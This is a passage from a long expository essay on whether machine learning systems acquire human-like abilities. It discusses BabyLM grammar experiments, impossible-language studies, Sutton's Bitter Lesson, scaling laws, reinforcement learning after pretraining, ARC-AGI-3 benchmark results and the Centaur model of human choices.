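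Hu and colleagues statistically compared the approaches used in all the 2024 entries. Building a new dataset was associated with an average gain of 4.8 points, a new training objective with 4.5 and a changed architecture with 3.5. Entries that used more computation also tended to score higher. The basic type of network made no statistically significant difference, and the best recurrent network, an older kind that processes words one at a time, did about as well as many transformers.

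Attempts to build in human-like biases about language were associated with a loss of 7.3 points. Presenting easy text before hard text, as parents might, was the most popular approach in both years but rarely helped. No entry that used images beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and Choshen and colleagues report the same for 2025. They also report that no model trained through interaction with another model beat the best models trained on text alone.

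These results seem to count against the strong reading, but not decisively. The successful changes to architecture were general engineering, and the ones modeled on people mostly failed. Blank-filling is even less human than next-word prediction, because it uses later words that a listener wouldn't have heard yet. But a failed attempt to build in innate structure may have used the wrong structure, and if the strong reading is right, we should expect such failures until someone finds the right one. The analysis also compares different teams' entries, so it can't fully separate the effect of an approach from the skill of the team that used it.

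### Testing Chomsky's example

Most of the constructions in BLiMP are common in ordinary text, so a high score is little evidence that a model has learned the rare ones in Chomsky's argument. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested the question rule directly. They trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words of conversations with children, then on turning statements into questions, using only examples that fit both rules. Both networks mostly learned the rule that children don't use. Bazin and colleagues report that in new sentences where the rules disagreed, the transformer followed the main-clause rule 26% of the time and the recurrent network 15%.

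Yang and colleagues tested four constructions that linguists often use in the argument. Besides questions, they included these:

- "islands", phrases that a question word can't be moved out of, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?";
- "binding", the rules for words like "himself", which exclude "The boy said the girl likes himself";
- "wanna", which can replace "want to" in "Who do you want to kiss?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?"

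The researchers trained transformers on text collections of different sizes, and the smaller ones were about three quarters transcribed speech. From these they removed every sentence they counted as direct evidence for the right rule, so the models had to rely on related sentences.

| Construction | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words (nothing removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56% | 54% | 52% |
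| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% |

Guessing would again score 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate grammar is not the only possible route to such knowledge. The results for islands and "wanna" support this, since the models did much better than chance without direct evidence. The results for questions give it little support, because the scores up to 50 million words were significantly above chance, but only just, and the score at 100 million words was not. Putting the direct evidence back into the smaller collections made no consistent difference.

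Models trained on far more text do better. An ordinary GPT-2, a 2019 model with the same architecture and 40 gigabytes of training text, scored 79% on the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test. So a transformer can learn the rule, but apparently not from what a child hears, which is between 6 and 60 million words by about age five. The comparison with children is only approximate, because experimenters get children to ask questions aloud, whereas the models only rate pairs of sentences.

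Yang and colleagues also tried adding three biases that the models lacked. They trained one model on nested brackets before it saw any English, to give it a preference for structures inside structures. They used grammatical analyses of the sentences to guide which words a second model connected. They gave a third a short memory that grew during training, based on a theory that young children learn grammar well because they can't hold much in mind. All three biases improved the models' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with the four constructions.

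Bazin and colleagues point to another difference between models and children. GPT-2 models scored 61% on BLiMP, a grammar test, whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. If models learned as children do, one would expect the kind of text to matter more. But the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that child-like text was much better for teaching models "wanna", which hardly ever appears in Wikipedia, while Wikipedia was slightly better for questions. Researchers also disagree about how much children depend on speech addressed to them.

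These experiments leave the fifth step of Chomsky's argument unproven. They do show that a standard transformer, trained in the ordinary way on as much text as a child hears, doesn't learn some of the grammar that children learn. Children have something these models lack, but it could be a bias specific to language, a better general learning rule or information that text doesn't contain.

### "Impossible" languages

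If people are born with a bias towards certain grammars, some imaginable languages should be impossible for a child to learn normally. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well and are therefore useless as theories of human language.

Kallini and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They changed English by rules that no known human language uses and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of a sentence or reversed part of it. Another moved the ending of a verb four words to the right, so that "She walks to the old school every day" became something like "She walk to the old school -s every day". They compared the models by perplexity, where a score of 20 means that a model is on average as uncertain about the next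 token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The models learned the impossible versions less well than English.

Part of this result is unsurprising, because random shuffling destroys information and any learner would predict the shuffled text less accurately, whatever its biases. The rule that counts four words is a better test, because the ending's position is fully predictable. But the linguist Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that the natural version put the ending right next to the verb. Models may have found that version easier because the distance was short, not because it avoided counting. A fair test would compare the counting rule with one that moves the ending just as far but places it by phrase structure, for example after the phrase that follows the verb.

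Later studies reached different conclusions. According to *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), a study of several languages by Yang and others found that GPT-2 tends to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but that its perplexity doesn't always separate the two. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied a stricter standard by testing whether the altered versions of a language differ from the original by more than real languages differ from each other. It concluded that the models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

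*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a large difference with two other altered versions of English. GPT-2's error was 0.83 on normal English, 1.63 when a rule based on odd and even numbers governed negation, and 1.81 on reversed text. Reversing text loses no information, and a perfect predictor would find a whole sentence equally predictable in either direction, so the higher error on reversed text must come from the learner. However, each version had only one training run, so nobody knows how much of the difference was chance.

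Together, these studies suggest that Chomsky and his co-authors were probably wrong to claim that a transformer learns every language equally easily. Its general architecture has biases, and some of them happen to suit human languages. However, all the studies used GPT-2, and none establishes that these biases match a child's. Comparing models with children also relies partly on assumption, because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language to see what happens.

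### Ingredients of human learning

Grammar is only one of the things that children learn from little experience. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, proposed a list of what a machine would need to learn as people do. Two items are abilities that infants have very early:

- intuitive physics, such as expecting objects to be solid and to go on existing when out of sight;
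- intuitive psychology, which is understanding that other people have goals and beliefs.

For example, a child who watches someone play an unfamiliar video game can assume that the figure on the screen is trying to get some things and avoid others. The child therefore quickly learns which objects are good and which are bad, whereas a system that learns only from reward has to learn this by trial and error.

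The other ingredients concern learning. People build causal models, which represent what makes things happen and not just what tends to occur together, so they can explain events and imagine how they might have gone differently. They combine familiar parts into new wholes (compositionality). They also use what they learned in earlier tasks to learn new ones faster. Lake and colleagues contrast these abilities with pattern recognition, which they thought described most neural networks of the time.

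Lake and colleagues say that their argument holds whether infants are born with the early abilities on the list or learn them. They expected future neural networks to have such abilities, either built in or acquired from related tasks, but they rejected the idea that the engineering trends of 2016 would lead to human-like learning. Some of their examples of human superiority, including speech recognition and language understanding, have become less convincing, but their point about efficiency has held up better. BabyLM systems learn a good deal of grammar from 100 million words but hardly any of the everyday knowledge about objects and people that children have long before they have heard that many words.

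One ingredient, the ability to combine known parts systematically as people do, turned out not to need a special architecture. Critics of neural networks had argued since the 1980s that they lacked it. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published an experiment in *Nature* with an invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "lug fep" should mean three blue ones. People who saw 14 examples got about 80% of new and often longer phrases right.

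Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks of this kind. Each task gave the words different meanings, so the network could do well only by working out those meanings from a few examples and combining them. After this training, it was about as accurate as people on the new language. It also made similar mistakes, such as translating each word separately and ignoring the operation, partly because the researchers had included human-like mistakes in its training.

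The network had the same architecture as networks that fail at such tasks, so its bias towards combining parts must have come from training. This counts against the view that engineers have to build every human-like bias into the architecture. But Lake and Baroni knew which skill they wanted and designed the tasks to teach it, much as the rewards in Avida led programs towards EQU. The skill was also narrow, since the network still failed when the correct output was longer than any in training. A child gets no such series of exercises, though ordinary conversation may offer something similar, because people constantly use known words in new combinations.

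### What machine learning suggests about human learning

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild asks what successful learning systems suggest about people. In *The New Associationism* (2026), he defends a modest version of associationism, the old theory that people and animals learn by gradually strengthening or weakening associations in response to experience. The theory lost ground in the twentieth century because many psychologists and philosophers thought this mechanism was too limited to explain language or reasoning.

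Rothschild argues that supervised learning is behind most of the recent successes of AI. In supervised learning, a system makes a guess, compares it with a target and adjusts itself to reduce the error. The standard example uses photographs that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat". A language model doesn't need people to label its targets, because the right answer is the next word in the text. AlphaZero has to create its own targets by searching ahead and playing games to the end. The systems differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the targets, and Rothschild thinks finding ways to produce them mattered as much as faster computers.

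Richard Sutton has objected that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature, because squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild agrees that animals rarely get labelled examples but suggests that nature may have ways to turn learning problems into supervised ones. For instance, an animal that predicts what it will see or hear next soon finds out whether it was right.

Rothschild asks what would follow if AI systems were useful models of human learning, and leaves it to psychology and neuroscience to find out whether they are. He grants that these systems use far more data than people, learn by procedures nobody has found in the brain and fail in ways people don't. He also accepts that their success depends on architectures far beyond anything the early associationists imagined.

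His case is strong against the claim that gradual learning from errors can't produce grammar at all. It doesn't explain how children learn grammar from so little language, and the BabyLM results make that gap clear. A child's brain might learn from errors throughout and still owe its efficiency to its architecture. That architecture could be simple, since the genome has room for a set of rules but not for a finished grammar. The associationists would then be right about how people learn, but engineers would still have to find the architecture that lets children learn so fast.

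## Large language models and the case for scaling

A transformer trained on only as much language as a child encounters misses some of the grammar that children learn, but companies train large language models on more than that. They improve these models largely by scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computation rather than changing their design. Supporters of scaling think this can produce general capabilities even if nobody discovers why children learn so efficiently.

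### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known argument for general methods. He looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use much more computation overtakes the program.

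The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs an understanding of chess. Programs using search and self-play had similar success at Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton attributes these results to computation getting steadily cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can improve a program only by adding knowledge, but far more computation becomes available within a few years.

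He concludes that people should stop building ideas about space, objects or other agents into AI, because the contents of minds are endlessly complex. They should build in only methods that can discover such things, and he names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit. This conflicts with Marcus's view that AI may need built-in representations of objects.

Sutton generalises from a few fields, and one of them, computer vision, includes an exception. He notes that modern networks still use convolution, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month that convolution is itself human knowledge about images. Sutton's argument is also only about capability, so it is unaffected by the defeated chess researchers' complaint that brute-force search was not how people played. That complaint does matter to anyone who wants a human-like mind.

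### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models improve predictably with scale. They measured a model's loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. When data and computation were plentiful, each doubling of the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

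*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows.

DeepMind's largest language model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so the formula gives

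1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly as much computation to train, and the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The smaller model should therefore be better. Hoffmann's team trained it, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on most tests. On a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla got 67.5% right and Gopher got 60%. The first scaling law had led companies to build models too large for their data, because Kaplan's team had advised spending most extra computation on parameters. Researchers at Epoch AI later found errors in the constants of the second law too, but agreed that parameters and data should be increased together. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

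In the same formula, halving the second term takes 7.7 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes 11.9 times as many tokens. Computation grows with the product of the two, so it has to increase about 90-fold to halve both. The formula describes only the kind of network that the researchers trained, and another architecture might learn as much from far less text. It also predicts only loss, not abilities. It can predict a drop in loss from 1.99 to 1.94, which lowers perplexity from about 7.3 to 6.9, but not which exams the better model will pass.

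### What it takes to predict text

Supporters of scaling expect models to gain new abilities as their prediction error falls. They reason that people wrote the training text while thinking about the world, so a program that predicts their words very well would have to represent much of what they were thinking about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that names the murderer on the last page, where a model has to follow the plot to predict the name.

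In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Sutton, who rejected it. Sutton said that a language model imitates people who have a model of the world but has no such model itself, and that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

An experiment from 2022 suggests that learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of what generates it, at least for a small world with strict rules. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network had never seen a board, but they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal in the new one.

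Prediction does not necessarily force a model to do this. Suppose the detective novel has 100,000 tokens and ten suspects. A model that guesses at random has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3, on the murderer's name, while a model that solves the case has a loss of zero. Averaged over the whole book, the difference is only 0.000023 per token. A model can reduce its loss much more by learning grammar and common phrases, and it may find a shortcut to the murderer's name, such as picking whichever character seemed most harmless. A perfect predictor would have to solve the case, but real models are far from perfect, and nobody can tell from the loss alone which inferences they have learned.

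### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces a system that continues documents. If it is given a question, it may respond with more questions. In 2022, OpenAI published a way to turn such a system into an assistant. People ranked several answers to the same request, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards answers that the second network scored highly. Researchers at Google showed the same year that models solve more problems when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought.

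OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned by reinforcement learning to write long and useful chains of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind in January 2025:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a problem that a computer can check.
2. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation.
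4. Gradient descent makes the tokens of answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. One DeepSeek model was trained this way, without human-written solutions at this stage, and its score on an American mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%.

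If all eight answers are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and pretraining provides one. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU had no such starting point, and none evolved EQU. Andrej Karpathy complains that the method is like sucking supervision through a straw, because one score for a long answer rewards every step in it, including the wrong turns the model had to correct.

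Reinforcement learning made a large difference on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs these tests, models with pretraining alone still did poorly on the puzzles in March 2026, so making models larger had not been enough to solve them. Models that reason before answering did much better. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists that model's scores as 97.5% on the 2019 puzzles and 90.4% on their harder successor.

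Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' code for colours, such as 3 for green, in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. A company can also have a model generate puzzles, solve them and learn from the correct solutions, millions of times. Models can also do fairly well without scale. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining that were competitive on the puzzles, though such networks can do nothing else.

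### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles, which makes practice less useful. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. It gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals. To make sure two games were different, the designers checked whether one program could solve both and be half as long as two separate programs.

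The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If people typically complete a level in *h* actions and a model takes *a*, the model's score for the level is

(*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 1. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, people need 10, 10 and 20 actions for the first three, and a model takes 10, 20 and 40 and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, and its score for the game is

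(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 15%.

At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 games that the foundation uses to compare commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next releases, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

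The 0.50% and 62.7% scores are closely but not exactly comparable. Both come from the standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. However, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the instructions now explicitly invite the model to write notes for later turns, and the foundation did not retest the six earlier models. But better instructions are unlikely to explain most of such a large increase.

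When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which was the designers' condition for keeping a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The games in the official test are harder for people too, so Astra's 62.7% is probably above the average tester's score.

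### Why Astra has two scores

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness. The standard harness keeps a model's visible notes from turn to turn but discards its private reasoning. OpenAI noticed this when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had to work out the game again after each move, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had Sol summarise long histories instead of dropping them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

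The foundation's second harness, the Provider Adapter, allows both. It made an even larger difference to Astra, especially when the model was set to do little or no reasoning before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
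| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the fair way to compare companies, because every model gets the same conditions. News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison and admitted that TNW had made it too. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems more appropriate, because human testers remembered what they had been thinking and would have done much worse if they had lost everything except their notes after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts such settings as long as they are available to all customers and were not developed for the test.

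With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more trial and error than people, even on games they solved, and it acknowledges that this prediction was wrong. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used the notation to plan. It still cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 plus a $5 bonus for a human tester.

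ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. The score also counts only the actions in a game, not the enormous amount of text and practice that came before. People outside OpenAI can't check how much of that practice resembled these games.

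Newer models have overtaken Astra on broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 59 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, two points ahead of Astra. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* then reports 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Reliability has not kept up with these gains, as the best result on a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers was Gemini 4 Carbon's 54, on a scale from −100 to 100.

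Systems that run without a large commercial model are also far behind on ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the offline competition, where programs have no network access and at most nine hours to play a different set of hidden games.

### Imitation and experience

People who defend language models like to cite Sutton's essay, but he does not think these models are the best example of its lesson. He told Patel in the interview that they use massive computation, as he recommends in the essay, but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as self-play overtook human expertise in Go.

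In his view, a language model learns what a person did in some situation and is supposed to do the same. Text doesn't show which response was right, and predicting it is not a goal, because a prediction doesn't change anything in the world. An animal acts, sees what follows and adjusts. He said a language model doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens, and in that sense it is never surprised.

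Patel answered that reinforcement learning gives models goals, and that one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of a mathematical step can be calculated, whereas people have to learn from experience how the physical world responds.

ARC-AGI-3, released after this exchange, tests part of Sutton's reply, because a player can find out what an action does only by trying it. Astra quickly learned what the actions did. In one test where it could also run its own code, it faced a maze with guards and wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Sutton was therefore wrong if he meant that a language model can't notice a surprise and act on it. However, the games are still simulations with fixed rules, and they are closer to mathematics than a kitchen is.

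Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how children learn. Sutton said that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and he denied that imitation is a basic form of learning in animals. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be very close to understanding human intelligence.

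If he is right about animals, engineers have trained language models in the reverse order, first on human culture and then by trial and error. The models therefore develop differently from people, whatever their capabilities turn out to be.

### "Ghosts"

Karpathy largely accepts this contrast but draws a milder conclusion. He calls language models "ghosts" because they come from imitating documents people left behind, not from evolution in a physical world. He sees pretraining as a crude but practical substitute for evolution, because it gives a network enough knowledge and skill for reinforcement learning to build on. He has suggested that language models may be to animals as aeroplanes are to birds.

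On this view, language models could become extremely capable without resembling people much. He also thinks they memorise too much, and that a better system would keep the methods of thinking it learned from text and look up most of the facts. In October 2025 he expected it to take about a decade to build an AI that could do the work of a human employee, partly because models do not keep learning on the job.

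### LeCun's predictions

Yann LeCun agrees with Sutton that learning matters more than built-in knowledge, but he says large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine has to learn how the world works mainly from video and other sensory data, and he left Meta to found a company that develops systems that learn this way.

One of his arguments compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he assumes that the two optic nerves together carry about 2 million bytes per second:

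16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

This is about as much as all the text used to train a large model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But sight isn't essential for learning to talk or for intelligence in general.

Two of his more specific claims have failed. In January 2022, LeCun said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He has also argued that errors must accumulate in long answers. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is

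(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e* is 0.1%, the chance of making no mistakes is 37% over 1,000 tokens and 0.005% over 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but a mistake need not ruin the answer. Models that reason at length often detect an error and go back, and reasoning models now do better when they write more.

His general claim is harder to test. Current models learn from images as well as text and get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, so if one succeeded, that would not show that text prediction alone was enough. His argument is strongest for skill with physical objects, and ARC-AGI-3, which uses coloured cells, tests very little of that skill.

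### Whether text reveals the design of a mind

Tsvi Benson-Tilles, who works on the theory of AI alignment, raises another doubt, that text is a poor source for learning the design of a mind. People write down their conclusions and some of their reasons but little about the processes that produced them, and those processes affect the text only indirectly. He compares the task to working out how a metal-casting machine works from commodity prices. He thinks it may be possible in theory but is a bad way to discover the important ideas.

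He thinks training on text explores only a small part of the space of possible structures and stays fairly close to its data. He also thinks evolution and human childhood use much richer kinds of feedback than a program gets from playing against copies of itself. He doesn't conclude that current methods must fail. He considers it overconfident either to expect human-level AI by about 2029 without special evidence or to put the probability below 0.05%.

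A model doesn't need the design of a human mind to match what human minds can do. Stockfish, for example, plays chess without anything like a chess player's brain. This is a good reply about capability, but making it means accepting Benson-Tilles's point about mechanism, since many different designs could produce the same text.

He has also said that a system close to general intelligence should show sudden gains in data efficiency in some fields, for example by inventing interesting mathematics from little data. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that mathematicians had worked on for decades. This goes well beyond repeating known proofs, but Sol had learned from a vast amount of existing mathematics, so the result doesn't show the data efficiency he described.

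### Learning after deployment

The most durable criticism is that language models stop learning when training ends. A model's parameters stay fixed during a game or conversation. Anything it finds out is held in its context, the text it can currently draw on, and is lost afterwards unless other software saves it. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is excellent evidence of learning within a context, but no evidence of learning that lasts from one task to the next, as a new employee's does.

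Sutton thinks this matters because the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. Each client, office and machine has peculiarities that no training text describes. Longer contexts and saved notes help, and the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% shows how much memory can matter even within one game. But it isn't clear whether notes can replace parameter changes when the work lasts for months, since a person could hardly learn to play the violin by reading notes from earlier lessons.

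Continuing to train the model is difficult because learning new things damages what it learned before. For example, a network that predicts *y* as *w* × *x* + *b* might learn *w* = 3 and *b* = 0 from the data point *x* = 2, *y* = 6. If it then trains only on *x* = 1, *y* = 5, gradient descent raises *w* and *b* equally until the prediction is right, at *w* = 4 and *b* = 1. The network now predicts 9 instead of 6 for the first data point, even though *w* = 1 and *b* = 4 would have fitted both.

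Sutton considers this an instance of a wider weakness. Gradient descent finds a solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works elsewhere. He told Patel that when networks generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. He may underrate gradient descent, since a network's architecture and training procedure give it biases that often help it generalise. But if he is right, researchers have been acting as a selection pressure, keeping the designs that generalise and dropping the rest.

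A solution would also be more useful to machines than to animals, because one digital system could pass on what it learned to all its copies. Sutton expects this to save more effort than learning from people could.

### What human text brings with it

Language models have acquired broad abilities although their builders never worked out which pressures produced the human mind. Those pressures may still have been necessary, since the models learn from text written by people whose brains evolved under them. The text also contains concepts, arguments, proofs and descriptions of other people's motives that human cultures have accumulated over thousands of years, so the models build on the results of both evolution and culture.

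Testing whether selection pressures are necessary would require a learner with no access to what those pressures produced, such as human writing. AlphaZero, the agents in XLand and the self-replicating programs come much closer to this than language models do, but they are all far narrower, and human designers still chose their games and rewards.

ARC-AGI-3 seems to fit this pattern too, even though its games exclude language and culture. The games still require ideas, such as solid objects and agents with goals, that many psychologists think human infants have innately. Astra did not start with these ideas, so it must have acquired them in training, on data full of human descriptions and pictures of objects and agents. People also designed the games for other people to enjoy, so a system that has learned human expectations has an advantage in guessing the goal.

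This argument preserves only part of the strong reading. Something like human evolution may have had to happen once before any machine could have these abilities, but it doesn't follow that engineers have to understand or repeat it. They can copy its results from text, much as a student can use calculus without rediscovering it. Not knowing the original evolutionary pressures is therefore a much smaller obstacle to human-level capability than the strong reading implies.

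A language model trained on text may copy the human mind only in part. Text contains what people could put into words and thought worth recording, which leaves out most of a carpenter's manual skill and most of what an infant learns before speaking. Text also reflects human drives, but a model trained on it does not necessarily acquire them. A model can describe hunger in detail because millions of hungry people have written about it, but it has never needed to eat.

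Researchers could test how far models depend on this inheritance by training one only on text from before some discovery and seeing whether it could make the discovery itself. Success would show that a model can go beyond the human results it was given, but not that it could do without them, because the scientists who wrote the earlier text had evolved brains too.

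## Whether trained models resemble human minds in behaviour and mechanism

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up the ways people choose, forget and make mistakes. Psychologists have measured these patterns in thousands of experiments, and researchers can run the same experiments on a model. It is harder to find out whether a model works the way a human mind does, because that depends on what happens inside the model.

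### Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Centaur*, 2024). To train it, the researchers rewrote 160 experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and other subjects, and contain more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

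The team started with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They kept those parameters fixed and trained a small set of extra ones to predict the participants' choices. Maia learned from human chess games in much the same way.

The researchers tested Centaur on a tenth of the participants, whom they had held out of training. They measured error as the average negative log probability the model assigned to the choices people actually made, which is how a language model's loss is calculated for next tokens. The formula e^(−error) converts this average back into a typical probability for a choice.

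| Model | Average error | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Models that psychologists designed for particular experiments | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The margin looks small, but people are partly unpredictable, and Centaur was ahead in nearly every experiment. It also predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in three new tasks. The first changed the story around a familiar decision problem from spaceships to magic carpets. The second gave people three options where similar training experiments had two. The third tested logical reasoning, which had no counterpart in the training data and is outside the scope of a conventional psychological model of gambling.

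### Predicting people without following instructions

Critics soon asked what Centaur's predictions were based on. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University removed the instructions from some of the experiments, and in another test they replaced them with a command to always give the same letter. A person who understood the command would have obeyed it, but Centaur often kept predicting what the original participants had chosen. On some tasks it still beat the psychologists' models. It generally did best with the original instructions, so they had some effect.

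One explanation is that Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices when it predicts the next one. Suppose someone picks the same option as last time in 80% of trials. A program that knows only this habit has an average error of

−(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.50

without any information about the task. Habits like this could account for a good part of Centaur's accuracy.

The false-command test is less damaging to Centaur than it looks. The earlier choices in the text came from people who had never received the command, so they appeared to be ignoring it. A good predictor should expect someone who has ignored a command 20 times to ignore it again. The test does show that Centaur is not acting as a participant, which it was not trained to do.

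Letting Centaur make all the choices itself is a more revealing test, because it then has no record of a real person's choices to guide it. Binz's team did this for a few tasks and reported human-like results, such as a similar tendency to try out uncertain options. But in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues found that the behaviour Centaur generated differed systematically from that of people, even though it predicted individual choices well.

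The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits and reported that it could recall a list of 256 digits, when most people manage about seven. A transformer can access any part of the text in its input, and training on people's choices did not give Centaur the limited memory that shapes many of those choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that nobody can interpret such a model's performance without carefully examining its training data.

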